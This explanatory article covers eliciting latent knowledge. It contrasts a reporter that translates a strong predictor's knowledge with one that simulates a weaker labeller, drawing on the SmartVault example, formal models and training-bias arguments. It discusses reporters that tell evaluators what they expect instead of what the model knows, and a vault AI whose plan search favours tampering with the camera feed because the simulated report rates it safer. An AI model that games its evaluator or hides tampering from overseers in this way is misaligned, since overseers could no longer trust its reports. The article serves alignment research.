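# When a strong predictor simulates a weaker model instead of translating its own knowledge

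## Background: two predictors and the reporter between them

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. A neural network trained to predict what a camera will show may learn facts about the scene that never appear on camera. The problem is to train the network to report those facts when asked. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) presented the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group. ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

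The problem can also arise between two neural networks. Both predict the same observations, one far better than the other, and the better one has to answer questions in the worse one's terms. It can translate its own knowledge or predict what the worse network would have said. Ordinary training may not distinguish between these strategies, for reasons easiest to see in ARC's original story, where a human asks the questions.

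### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that guards a diamond. Its sensors and actuators are too complicated for the owner to operate by hand, so an AI system operates them. The system's central part is a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. The system searches over many action sequences, rates the predicted footage for each using a model trained on human judgements, and carries out the highest-rated sequence.

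A search like this finds any plan that makes the footage look good, whether it stops the robber, swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the real one is gone. Extra cameras would catch some of the swaps and tampering, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to depend on them. A clever enough plan might defeat any set of sensors, and they thought it dangerous to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

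Their alternative was to ask the predictor. Suppose it forecasts, correctly, that a robber will get in and that the camera will nonetheless show a diamond on its pedestal. Somewhere in the calculation there has to be something that stands for the tampering, or the forecast would have shown an empty pedestal. (On a single input the predictor might get the footage right by luck, since a faked picture of a safe diamond looks just like a real one. Over many inputs, with many robbers and many plans, luck is not a good explanation.)

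Whether the diamond is in the room is a *latent variable*, a quantity that a model represents internally but does not observe. A model's *ontology* is the whole set of latent variables and relations it uses to describe the world. Christiano and colleagues do not formally define what it means for a network to "know" a fact, but they give informal signs. One is that some feature of the network's computation reliably tracks the fact and helps the network predict well. They also limit themselves to straightforward questions with unambiguous answers, such as where the diamond is, and set aside philosophically difficult cases.

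### Direct translator and human simulator

The *reporter* is the part of the system that answers questions. In ARC's design, it is a second output head on the network that turns the predictor's internal computation into answers instead of footage. Training it requires labelled examples, but people would mislabel the cases that matter most. The obvious plan is to train on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering it attempts is easy for people to see and label. The hope is that the reporter will keep answering honestly when the plans get harder to follow.

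To work out what such training might produce, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables depend on which. The predictor fixes the nodes for the actions and the first part of the footage, computes a joint probability distribution over all the others, and reads off the second part of the footage. They assumed that the human labeller also uses a Bayes net, but with different nodes, and infers their values from the actions and both parts of the footage. Real networks are surely messier, but ARC wanted a training method that works however the network works internally, so one plausible case of failure is enough to reject a method.

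Two very different reporters fit this picture. The *direct translator* computes each node of the human's net from the predictor's nodes, so its answer is what a human should believe given everything the predictor has inferred. If the human thinks of the diamond as "inside the vault", "in the robber's pack" or "out of the country", while the predictor stores what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the diamond among those points and picks the matching option. The *human simulator* carries over only the actions and the footage, runs the human's own inference on them, and reports what a human would believe after watching the video.

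On easy cases, the footage shows what happened and the human reads it correctly, so both reporters always give the right answer. They therefore have identical loss, the error score that training reduces, and nothing in the data favours the translator. The data may even favour the simulator, because people produced the labels by watching footage and the simulator reproduces that process exactly. When a labeller makes a mistake, the simulator makes the same mistake and gets a lower loss than the translator.

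One possible fix is to get labels from someone who knows more than the viewer. ARC considered letting a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the result. Suppose the camera software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a human could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses 9. The observer happens to check 12, 90 and 17, and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer now loses points, while the translator does not.

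This rules out the plain human simulator, but not a reporter that reasons from the footage in the human's ontology more thoroughly than any human does, checking all hundred vulnerabilities instead of three. Such a *best-effort simulator* would match the operator's labels about as well as the translator does. It fails only when the tampering depends on something absent from the human's ontology. ARC's example is a physical effect in transistors that corrupts memory under conditions a human would think harmless. In that case, the translator can still report that the diamond is gone, even though it can't explain how in human terms.

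ARC calls the task of matching up two such models of the world *ontology identification*. In a simple example, the human's model uses rigid bodies and the predictor's uses atoms. Christiano and colleagues expected the real mismatches to be messier, with parts of the predictor's reasoning that correspond to nothing a human would recognise as a concept.

### A network in the human's place

Very little of this depends on the labeller being human. The labeller only needs to have its own ontology, infer latent variables from observations, and miss things that the predictor catches, and a smaller network can do all three. Here, the more capable network is the *strong predictor* and the less capable one is the *weak model*. The reporter reads the strong predictor's internal state and answers in the weak model's terms. It could be a direct translator, which maps the strong predictor's latent variables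 onto the weak model's, or a *weak-model simulator*, which gives the answer the weak model would reach from the observations.

An input on which those two give different answers is a *disagreement input*. Carried over to the vault, with the question "is the diamond in the room?" and a strong predictor that has correctly worked out what happens, the cases look like this:

| What happens | Direct translator | Weak-model simulator | Best-effort simulator |
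|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it, using a camera trick the weak model could represent but overlooks | No | Yes | No |
| A robber takes it, using a trick with no counterpart in the weak model's ontology | No | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows are disagreement inputs. A training set containing only the first two rows cannot distinguish any of the reporters from each other, and adding the third row does not rule out the best-effort simulator.

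The failure has no standard name when the model being simulated is a machine rather than a person. The argument is ARC's with a weak model in place of the human, and its clearest statement comes from OpenAI. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when people supervise models smarter than themselves, using a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned a small language model on true labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. The larger model might apply what it already knew about the task, or it might learn to predict how the small one would label each example. They identified this second outcome with ARC's human simulator.

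Parts of the idea appeared earlier. In a footnote to the 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues wrote that, given time, they would like to attack proposals by testing them with weaker training data against held-out overseers. *Abstraction, Agents, and ELK*, Viteri's entry in ARC's prize contest on the problem, suggested an experiment in which both the "human" and the machine are neural networks.

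The arrangement has since become routine. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used it with 12 pairs of weak and strong models on 15 language tasks. It also resembles how developers train commercial models. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, points out in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* that the labeller in preference training is often a weaker model or a non-expert, and that a plausible lie could fool either. For some systems, then, the weak model is the actual supervisor rather than a stand-in for one.

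### What the substitution buys, and what it costs

The most immediate advantage of using a weak model in place of a human labeller is that an experimenter can run it on any input. With a human, the claim that a reporter's output matches "what the human would say" rests on a guess or on expensive hours of questioning. A weak model produces an answer in milliseconds, as many times as needed, even on footage nobody would show a person. Checking whether a reporter copies the weak model on an input where the two predictors disagree then takes one extra run.

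Researchers can also inspect the weak model's internals, whereas nobody can inspect a human's Bayes net, so ARC had to imagine one. In a network, the variable for "diamond in the room", if there is one, is a pattern of activations that someone can look for, and so is the inference that leads to it. EleutherAI's *weak to strong* repeated the OpenAI set-up with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the smaller model and Llama 3 8B as the larger, and included experiments with probes, small classifiers that read a network's activations. Both models have public weights, so ordinary researchers can look for these patterns in both.

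The problem that worried ARC is hard because no one has the right answers, but in an experiment someone can have them and keep them out of training. Paul Christiano had already proposed this in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, a 2021 post whose example is a language model trained on both English and French. Researchers would train the model to answer questions about French grammar and the meanings of words, and at most to give plausible-sounding answers about tone. They would then ask it whether a French writer sounds angry or sad, and bilingual speakers would mark the answers. The model has this information because it uses tone to predict the next word, and the experiment tests whether the model will report it. Burns and colleagues similarly withheld true labels from the large model's training and scored it against them afterwards.

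Burns and colleagues acknowledged two problems with substituting a small model for a human. First, future models will probably have detailed representations of human behaviour, since human writing fills their training data, but a strong network may have no ready-made representation of how a particular small network goes wrong. Simulating the weak model could therefore be harder to learn than simulating a human, so an experiment that finds little simulation is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Finding that reporters do learn to copy a weak model they had to learn from scratch would be more informative, because copying humans should be easier still. The second problem is leakage. A language model has already read a great deal of human-level work on the tasks, which may make its knowledge artificially easy to draw out compared with knowledge no human has written down.

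These experiments also differ from ARC's vault case. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned the whole large model, so one network was both the strong predictor and the reporter, and their labels concerned things like the sentiment of a text or the best move in a chess position. In ARC's case, a predictor predicts observations, a separate reporter reads its state, and the questions are about what lies behind the observations. The experimental results are relevant to ARC's case, but they don't settle it.

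Two separate questions remain. The first is whether a reporter trained on a weak model's answers learns to predict the weak model. Equal loss shows only that it could. The second is whether an investigator with *full access*, meaning the ability to read, run and edit the weights and activations of both networks, could tell that it had. In its contest announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC said it suspected that better data alone would not solve the problem, and that a solution would probably have to look at the model's structure as well as its behaviour. When the labeller is human, half of the relevant structure is in a brain that the investigator can't inspect this way. With two networks, the investigator can inspect all of it, but still has to know what a translation would look like inside the network.

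## Translation and simulation as two functions

An investigator looking for a translation inside a network has to know what kind of function it is. Paul Christiano wrote down such a function in 2021, before the ARC report came out, along with the one he feared training would produce instead. He was writing about a human and an AI, but the mathematics is the same when the weak model replaces the human, as it does here.

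### The two models

Christiano described a model of the world as four objects, so the weak model is W = (S, P, Ω, O).

- S is a set of *trajectories*. Each one is a complete history of events in the weak model's terms, such as a list of solid objects and where each of them goes.
- P is a probability distribution over S. It covers how things probably start (the diamond is on its pedestal) and how they probably go on (it stays there unless somebody moves it).
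- Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos.
- O is a function from S to Ω. It gives the footage that each trajectory would produce.

The strong predictor is W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′). Both models share Ω because both networks predict the same footage, but everything else can differ. A trajectory in S′ might specify what occupies every point in space, including the contents of the camera's memory.

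One more function, Answer, takes a question and a probability distribution over S and returns an answer. If the question is whether there is a cat in the room, and most of the probability is on trajectories where the cat has just walked out, the answer might be that there was one until recently. Answer works only on S, so the reporter needs a way to get from S′ to S.

### Two routes from S′ to S

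The direct translator uses a map c from S′ to S, which takes each of the strong predictor's trajectories to the weak model's description of the same events. It might group particles into objects, or sort plants into the weak model's categories. Given a question q and an observation ω, the translator works like this:

1. Keep only the trajectories in S′ that would produce ω, and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. The result is P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω), the strong predictor's view of what happened.
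2. Apply c to each of those trajectories and move its probability along with it. Where several land on the same trajectory in S, add their probabilities together.
3. Apply Answer to the resulting distribution over S.

In one line, the translator computes Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))).

The weak-model simulator puts a different map in step 2:

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

The simulation function takes one of the strong predictor's trajectories, works out what footage it would produce, and discards the trajectory. It then runs the weak model's inference on the footage alone. The result is a distribution over S rather than a single trajectory, because many of the weak model's trajectories may fit the same footage.

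The trajectory s′ affects c*(s′) only through the footage, so any two trajectories that look the same on camera have the same image under c*. Christiano's illustration was a real cat in a room and a hacked camera showing a video of a cat. The map c sends the real cat to "real cat" and the hacked camera to "hacked camera", while c* sends both to "real cat". (He hoped to exploit this by requiring that c respect small changes to the scene, c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′)), where f′ and f make the same change t in each model.)

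In the vault example, the reporter answers questions about footage that doesn't exist yet, so the strong predictor assigns probabilities to possible trajectories, which may produce different videos. The simulator runs the weak model's inference on each trajectory's video and averages the results using those probabilities.

Christiano and colleagues wrote both reporters, the translator and the simulator, as short programs for Conway's Game of Life, a world where nothing is vague. It is a grid of live and dead cells that changes by fixed rules. The predictor reasons about individual cells. The humans see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and from those totals they infer objects, such as a thing of size 5 that moves diagonally. Every question asks for the probability that a given object is at a given place at a given time. The translator looks up the pattern of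 cells that makes up the object, then adds up the probabilities of all cell histories that have the pattern at that place and time. The simulator reduces each cell history to block totals, runs the human inference on those totals, and averages the answers.

### The vault in numbers

Suppose that S contains only three trajectories, with the probabilities below.

| Weak model's trajectory | Prior | Camera shows | Weak model, given a diamond on camera | Translator, on the unusual actions |
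|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | 0.90 | Diamond | 98.9% | 5% |
| Stolen in plain view | 0.09 | Empty pedestal | 0% | 0% |
| Stolen behind a faked feed | 0.01 | Diamond | 1.1% | 95% |

When the camera shows a diamond, the weak model can rule out the theft in plain view. That leaves 0.90 + 0.01 = 0.91 of the probability, of which 0.01 is on the faked feed. The probability that the diamond is gone is therefore 0.01/0.91, or 1.1%.

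On routine inputs the strong predictor represents far more detail than the weak model, but once c has sorted its trajectories into these three groups, the totals match the weak model's. The translator's answer is therefore also 1.1%. The two maps agree only on average, because they differ on every trajectory that shows a diamond. For example, c sends a trajectory with a safe diamond entirely to "safe", whereas c* sends it to 98.9% "safe" and 1.1% "faked". The two answers also match before there is any footage. The translator adds 0.09 and 0.01 to get a 10% chance that the diamond will be gone. The simulator assigns probability 0.91 to a diamond on camera and 0.09 to an empty pedestal, so its answer is 0.91 × 1.1% + 0.09 × 100%, which is also 10%.

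Suppose a sequence of actions repeatedly reads one address in the vault's computer memory. The strong predictor's model includes the physics by which this corrupts neighbouring memory and lets someone fake the camera feed. It assigns 95% probability to trajectories with a faked feed and 5% to trajectories where the diamond stays put, and a diamond appears on camera in all of them. The weak model's S contains a faked feed but not this way of producing one, so the weak model's probabilities don't change.

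The translator gives a 95% chance that the diamond is gone. The simulator gives 1.1%, because all the strong predictor's trajectories produce the same video, and the weak model always assigns 1.1% given that video. The simulator would give the same figure if the strong predictor had assigned a probability of 5% or 100% to the faked feed.

The simulator's errors can also lead the vault's AI to choose a bad plan. The simulator reports a 10% chance of theft for an ordinary plan and 1.1% for the one that corrupts the camera, so tampering looks about nine times safer than guarding the diamond. If the AI prefers plans with a low reported chance of theft, a strong enough search will tend to find the tampering, because real security could hardly get the figure that low.

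The translator can also be wrong, because it reports what the strong predictor's model implies, and there was a 5% chance that the diamond was safe all along. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes truthful answers from honest ones. An answer is *truthful* if it gives the actual value of the variable in question, and *honest* if it gives the value that the system's model makes most probable, given what the system observes. In the 5% case, the translator's honest answer, "gone", is false, and the simulator's answer, "in the room", is true by luck. The map c concerns honesty, and getting closer to the truth requires a better predictor.

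### Three reporters that do without c

The formula for c* assumes that the weak model applies the rules of probability perfectly when it computes P(s | O(s) = ω), but no real network does. When the weak model makes mistakes, "simulating the weak model" could mean several things, and the resulting reporters behave differently.

A reporter can simply copy the weak model's outputs. If the weak model underrates rare events and gives 0.2% where the correct figure is 1.1%, the reporter also gives 0.2%. If the weak model mistakes a badly lit diamond for an empty pedestal, the reporter says the pedestal is empty. Friedl and colleagues call a system that gives whatever answer its evaluator thinks is true an *evaluation simulator*, and they note that the evaluator need not be a human. They proved that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every system that performs optimally under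 all conditions by the evaluator's standard is an evaluation simulator. They also proved that when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would err on some input outside the training set, a training method with no preference among equally capable systems may still produce an evaluation simulator.

**Best-effort simulation.** This reporter checks all hundred camera tricks that S can represent, while the weak network checks three. The example splits the 0.01 probability of a faked feed across the hundred tricks and assumes that each leaves some trace in the actions. If a thief uses a trick that the weak network doesn't check, the weak network still puts the chance of theft at 1.1%, while the best-effort simulator finds the trick and puts the chance close to 100%. Perfect inference is generally infeasible (if the footage showed an encrypted message, the reporter would have to break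 the cipher), so Christiano and colleagues assumed only that the reporter does as well as it can. The memory trick is not among the hundred, so when a thief uses it, the best-effort simulator finds no trace of any trick it can represent, rules them all out, and puts the chance of theft close to 0%. Because it checks more tricks, its answer is further from the strong predictor's 95% than the weak network's 1.1% is.

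c* can describe two different reporters, depending on how one reads the formula. If P(s | O(s) = ω) is whatever the weak network computes, c* is the plain weak-model simulator. If it is the exact conditional probability, c* is the best that a best-effort simulator could achieve. With three trajectories, the inference is trivial and both readings give the same result, but with real networks they will differ.

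**Giving the answer that scores best.** Christiano called this one InstrumentalAnswer. Let r(p, ω) be the score a reporter gets for the distribution p once the labeller has seen the footage ω. InstrumentalAnswer reports

argmax over p of E[r(p, ω)]

where the expectation runs over the footage that the strong predictor forecasts. Its behaviour depends entirely on r. If r is a logarithmic score that rewards p for matching the weak model's own probabilities, the best report is the simulator's, 1.1%. If r is simply the probability that p puts on whichever trajectory the weak model finds likeliest, the best report puts everything on "safe", and the chance of theft comes out as 0%.

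This matters for attempts to fix the problem by changing the scoring rule. The plain simulator's answers are spread out because c* returns every trajectory that fits the footage, so Christiano pointed out that a penalty on uncertainty could let the translator outscore it. Requiring certain answers to be statistically independent of each other might also exclude it. But by definition, no reporter can outscore InstrumentalAnswer, so a new scoring rule can exclude the plain simulator without producing a translator.

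None of these reporters contains c. If an investigator runs the weak model and finds that its outputs often differ from the reporter's, that rules out only the copy.

### When a translation exists

So far c has been taken for granted. Christiano and colleagues admit in a footnote that they have no precise way to specify it, or even a precise reason to expect it to exist. Their intuition is that both models predict well because each corresponds somehow to reality. A translation would go from the strong predictor's model to reality, and from there to the weak model's. The simulator connects the two models through the footage instead. This explains why c ought to exist but doesn't help compute it, because nobody has a copy of reality to use in the calculation. They avoid this problem by working with cases like the Game of Life, where the right translation is obvious.

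Good predictions alone don't guarantee a translation. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that two theories can agree on everything observable but share no internal structure. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) worked out what else is needed. In their setup, two models agree on the probabilities of two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each model's latent must account for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so that the two are independent once the latent is known, a condition they call *mediation*. They asked when the first model's latent is guaranteed to be a function of the second's, whatever latent the second model uses.

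The first model's latent must also be *redundant*, meaning that X₁ alone determines it and so does X₂ alone. A latent with both properties is called *natural*. An example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can estimate it well from one small region, and given the temperature, the details of two distant regions are independent.

If X₁ and X₂ each determine the first model's latent, they share that information. Because the second model's latent also mediates, everything they share has to pass through it, so the second latent must determine the first. Redundancy is also necessary, because the second model could use either X₁ or X₂ as its latent, and the guarantee has to cover both choices.

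The result also holds approximately. If the second model's latent mediates to within ε₁ bits, and each observable determines the first model's latent to within ε₂ bits, then the second latent determines the first to within ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits. Wentworth and Lorell checked this on a coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. Knowing one batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether heads or tails came up more often in the other, so the coin's bias determines the more common side to within about 0.12 bits.

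If we take the weak model as the first and the strong predictor as the second, this looks like a condition for c to exist, at least for one latent variable at a time. But it is of limited help in the vault. If X₁ and X₂ are two stretches of footage, the footage already determines any exactly redundant variable, so the weak model can read it off the video, and translation and simulation agree. The approximate version averages errors over all inputs. In the three-trajectory vault, a single frame leaves only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty, on average, about whether the diamond is gone, so the variable looks almost redundant. But all of that uncertainty comes from the faked feed, which is the case that matters.

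The theorem also assumes that the models make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but here one model predicts much better than the other. On the memory trick, the weak model gives a 91% chance of a diamond on camera, and the strong predictor gives 100%. Wentworth and Lorell allow the models to disagree about other things. One could choose quantities that the camera doesn't record and both models predict equally well, such as the weight on the pedestal in the morning and in the evening. The theorem might then imply something about a hidden variable.

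A variable that fails the test may still have a translation, because the theorem is about guarantees that hold for every latent the other model might have used, while a trained network has one particular set of latents. Wentworth and Lorell point out that networks trained separately often end up with similar internal representations. Finding out whether c exists for two particular networks therefore requires examining them.

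### What c leaves out

Even a perfect c loses information. If the strong predictor tracks bacteria and the weak model has no such concept, c drops every fact about which bacteria are where. The weak model may still have the concept "sick", so the translator can report that Alice is sick but not why, and the weak model treats her illness as random. If the weak model lacks "sick" too, it treats her cough as random as well.

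Suppose we remove a state from the vault example, so that S contains only "safe" and "stolen in plain view". When the feed is faked, the diamond is gone but the camera shows a diamond, and no state in S fits both facts. For the question "is the diamond in the room?", c should map the faked feed to "stolen in plain view", which gets the diamond's location right even though that trajectory would have produced different footage. The map c* can't do this, because it returns only trajectories that match the video. A good translation will therefore sometimes give the weak model a state that contradicts the weak model's own observations, and a check that c always reproduces the footage would reject that translation.

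Christiano worried at first that these losses might make even honest answers useless. For example, tiny machines invisible in the human's ontology could be running the world while the translated description showed people in charge. He came to think this was probably not a problem in itself, because events people can't understand do harm only through consequences they can understand. He called this view tentative, and it depends on the translator describing those consequences correctly.

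The right translation is sometimes unclear. If Alice has a few unusual bacteria in her lungs that will never make her ill, c has to classify her as "sick" or "not sick", and neither is clearly correct. Christiano and colleagues discuss people who believe that miasma causes flu and who question a system that knows about viruses. If ten people fall ill after a party, the system should probably answer that there was miasma, since the word refers to whatever actually makes people fall ill together, but if somebody poisoned the guests one by one, it should answer that there wasn't. They would not count a failure on miasma against any method, because the human concept is too vague to determine what counts as a failure.

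Because of cases like these, Christiano and colleagues kept to unambiguous questions, a restriction they call *narrow* elicitation. Showing that a method fails requires showing that the system understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it has the information to do better. A thief who steals the diamond and leaves a fake is therefore a better test case than someone who replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years, which is too ambiguous to use. The restriction is partly for convenience, since existing methods already fail on the plain cases. Christiano and colleagues also thought plain answers might be enough for safety, because people who can tell whether they are alive, well and free to think can leave the harder questions for later. Friedl and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that the system and the evaluator share the same variables.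 They leave open what an honest answer would be when the question is about something that corresponds to nothing in the system's own model.

People know that they mean the diamond and not its picture, but if the weak model is a small network trained only on footage from honest cameras, it may have a single variable that tracks both, because the two always matched in its data. If that variable represents "diamond on camera", then 100% is the correct translation on the memory trick as well, and there is no hidden knowledge to report. An experimenter has to establish that the weak model treats a stolen diamond behind a faked feed differently from a safe one before expecting the two maps to disagree.

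## Why training can favour predicting the weak model

Even if a good translation c exists, training may produce a reporter that never uses it. Christiano gave two reasons in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. First, the simulator can copy predictable errors in the labels. Second, an AI that already predicts people for other purposes can reuse that ability to answer questions, but may have to build a translation into their language from scratch. He soon added that simulation might be the simpler program even if the labels were perfect and the AI had no existing ability to reuse.

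### What label errors cost the translator

On the memory trick, the translator puts the chance that the diamond is gone at 95%, and the weak model puts it at 1.1%. Suppose that the weak model's probabilities serve as the training labels and that training uses the usual logarithmic loss. This loss multiplies each label probability by minus the natural logarithm of the reporter's probability, then adds up the results. Its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. On one such input, the losses are:

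- Translator: −(0.989 × ln 0.05 + 0.011 × ln 0.95) = 2.963 nats
- Simulator: −(0.989 × ln 0.989 + 0.011 × ln 0.011) = 0.060 nats

The translator's loss is 2.90 nats higher than the simulator's. The simulator's loss isn't zero because the label is uncertain, but no reporter can have a lower loss. The gap would be wider if the strong predictor were better informed, reaching 6.77 nats if it were 99.9% sure of the theft.

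If a training set of a million examples contains 1,000 of these inputs, and the two reporters agree on all the others, the translator's total loss is higher by 1,000 × 2.903 = 2,903 nats, or 2,903 / 0.693 ≈ 4,200 bits. Averaged over the whole set, the difference is about 0.003 nats per example, which would be easy to miss on a training curve.

Whether 4,200 bits is enough to matter depends on how strongly training favours simple functions. One way to model that preference is *minimum description length*, which scores a reporter by the number of bits needed to describe it and to encode the labels given its predictions. The translator scores better only if its description is at least 4,200 bits shorter than the simulator's. That is a small difference, roughly the size of 260 parameters stored at 16 bits each. But the number of bits needed to encode the translator's errors grows with the data,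 while the reporters' descriptions stay the same length. With a billion examples and the same rate of disagreement, the translator's description would have to be 4.2 million bits shorter. With enough data, the simulator would score better no matter how much simpler the translator was.

Christiano and colleagues accepted that, in some sense, getting the translator requires zero systematic error. They nevertheless put the issue aside, because they thought labels were easier to fix than a training process that prefers the wrong function. If training did prefer the translator, it would also tolerate a few bad labels. For example, if 10,000 examples were enough to teach the translator, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would do no harm. (The rate in the vault calculation is 1 in 1,000.)

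Some of their suggested fixes work less well when the labeller is a small network. One is to penalise an answer only when the labeller is confident that it's wrong. In the vault, the weak model assigns a 98.9% probability to the diamond being safe both on the memory trick and on a routine night, so any confidence threshold either keeps both labels or drops both. Another is to have an AI critic point out how a label might be mistaken, so that the labeller can withhold judgement. Unlike a person, a network trained only on footage can't follow the critic's argument.

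A third suggestion, better suited to the two-network case, is to look for bad labels with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example changed a model's behaviour. If training tends to favour the translator and a few bad labels push it the other way, those labels should have an unusually large effect on the reporter's answers to disagreement inputs, so influence functions might find them. The method needs some disagreement inputs to test on, which an experimenter who knows the true answers can supply.

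A network's errors also differ from a person's in how predictable they are, and only predictable errors help the simulator. When a tired person clicks the wrong button, neither reporter can predict the error, and it raises the training loss of both. A trained network normally gives the same output for the same input, so in principle all of its errors are predictable. How many of them a strong model learns to reproduce in practice is an empirical question.

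Labels can favour simulation even when they contain no errors. A commenter on *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* pointed out that many sentences may answer a question correctly, but the reporter has to produce the one the labeller would have written. Getting the wording right probably takes a fairly good model of how the labeller thinks. Christiano proposed in reply to change the training objective so that it penalises a reporter only for answers that are unambiguously worse than an alternative.

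### Comparing the lengths of two programs

Now suppose the labels are perfect and the training set contains no disagreement inputs. Both reporters then have the same loss, so the outcome depends on training's *inductive bias*, its tendency to settle on some functions over others that fit the data equally well. Christiano treated the problem as a comparison between two programs, assuming that training tends to find the shorter one.

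Christiano already had a scheme in which including a translation could make the whole program shorter. An AI that predicts the world has to predict the people in it, so its world model includes a model of people. The scheme removes that part, writes down the translation, and then fills the gap with a model of people whose predicted answers agree with the translator's on a small set of questions with known correct answers. The agreement rules out most candidates, so specifying the right one takes fewer bits. If the translation takes 1,000 bits and only one candidate in 2^1,500 agrees with it, the program saves 1,500 bits on the model of people and is 500 bits shorter overall. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up he helped produce, identifies numerous problems with the scheme and ways to patch some of them.

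Christiano then asked whether the scheme would still work when the AI and the human have different world models, W′ and W. He compared these two programs:

- **Good:** Specify W′ with the hole in it, the map c, and the function Answer. Fill the hole with a model of people whose predicted answers match the translator's.
- **Bad:** Specify W′ with the hole in it, and Answer. Fill the hole and specify W, such that the predicted answers match the simulator's and W is consistent with W′. For instance, the two might have to give roughly the same probabilities to the footage in the training set.

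Most parts of the two programs cancel when we compare them. The good program still has to specify c, and the bad one has to specify W. Specifying W takes less information than it otherwise would because W must be consistent with W′.

These description lengths are related, because c and W′ together nearly determine a W. Applying c to all of the AI's trajectories gives a probability distribution over the human's trajectories, which is most of what a world model is. One can therefore specify the human's world model either by choosing c or by describing W directly. Christiano suspected that describing W directly takes fewer bits. People may have arrived at their world model through something like a search for simple models that predict well. If so, a code that gives simple models short descriptions is close to ideal for describing it, and there is no particular reason why choosing c should work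 as well. He called the argument shaky and wanted to check it on specific examples.

The comparison is simpler when a network asks the questions. The weak model doesn't normally appear in the footage, so the strong predictor needs no model of it and there is no hole to fill. That leaves only the length of c to compare with the length of W given W′. Unfortunately, without a hole there is also no saving from specifying its contents more briefly, and that saving was supposed to offset the length of c.

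### Why the translator can be longer

A translator is arguably simpler than a simulator, because it needs only a definition of each of the weak model's concepts in the strong predictor's terms. A simulator needs the whole weak model, including its concepts, the relations between them, and a procedure for inference. A penalty on complexity, such as weight decay, which pushes a network's parameters towards zero during training, should therefore favour translation. The advantage would be greater for a reporter that answered only one kind of question, such as where diamonds are, because translation would need only a few definitions while simulation would still need the entire weak model.

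Christiano and colleagues considered this argument and found a counterexample. The simulator's length depends only on the weak model, but the translator's can grow with the strong predictor. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. If the predictor represents the room as rigid bodies, the definition of a person might be fairly short. If it represents molecules instead, the definition needs an extra layer, and representing atoms or fields would add more. Eventually, the definition of a person could be longer than the whole weak model, even if the reporter answers no other question. They admitted that this example isn't particularly realistic, since physics has a limited number of layers, but they thought other kinds of mismatch could have the same effect.

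In their Game of Life example, the human model has seven types of object, each with a size, a behaviour and an origin. Type D, for example, has size 5, moves diagonally at speed 1, and comes out of active regions on 2% of steps. The simulator's main component is a function called `human_inference`, which needs little more than these facts about each type. The translator's main component, `convert_pattern`, has to return the exact arrangement of live and dead cells that makes up the object.

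The arrangement of a five-cell object is short. But suppose the objects are spaceships (patterns that travel across the grid) that each occupy a million cells. Writing down the arrangement cell by cell then takes a million bits. The human model still needs only a size, a speed and a few rates, and a size of a million takes about 20 bits to write down. Christiano and colleagues concluded that the description of the human rules grows more slowly than the number of cells, while the description of the patterns grows in proportion to it, so the translator can end up longer once the objects are large enough.

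The example may exaggerate the translator's length, because not every large pattern needs a long description. A short program can generate a very regular spaceship. A reporter could also identify a pattern by what it does, such as "the smallest pattern that moves at this speed in this direction". This description is short however large the pattern is, although finding the pattern from it could require a very long search.

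*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier analysis from a week's work with Christiano, makes simulation look even simpler. In its version, a network answers questions such as whether a region will be "soup", a churning mass of cells, or "still life", which is stable. The labels come from people who have seen what happened next, so the network must learn the real rules of the grid to match them. It also needs the human model of soup and still life, because the questions are about those things. Once it has both models, simulation requires only a few extra bits to generate the cell counts and run the human inference on them, while translation also requires c. The two methods give different answers when soup regulates its own cell counts so that it looks like still life.

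This comparison may understate the simulator's relative complexity, because it assumes that either reporter would need the human model. In Christiano's formulas, the translator uses the set of trajectories S and the function Answer, but not the probabilities P or the observation function O. In the Game of Life, the probabilities account for nearly all of the simulator's complexity. If a network can understand a question about soup without learning how often soup emits gliders, then the simulator has to learn something that the translator doesn't need.

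### Penalising slow reporters

Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about training reporters with a penalty on computation time. The simulator has to run inference over the whole human model to answer even one question, while the translator may only have to look up the answer in the predictor's state.

Translation can also require more computation when the predictor is large. If its Bayes net has 10^13 nodes, answering almost any question may mean reading a great many of them. In the Game of Life, the translator has to check every cell in a pattern, so its work grows in proportion to the pattern's size. The simulator's work grows more slowly, assuming human observations become coarser as objects get larger.

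But the best-effort simulator takes longer to run when it is harder to work out what happened from the footage. The strong predictor has already done the equivalent work to forecast the footage, and the translator can reuse it. For example, while the simulator tests a hundred camera tricks one by one, the translator can read off which trick the predictor rates most likely. The translator's advantage could grow as the predictor gets better at inference.

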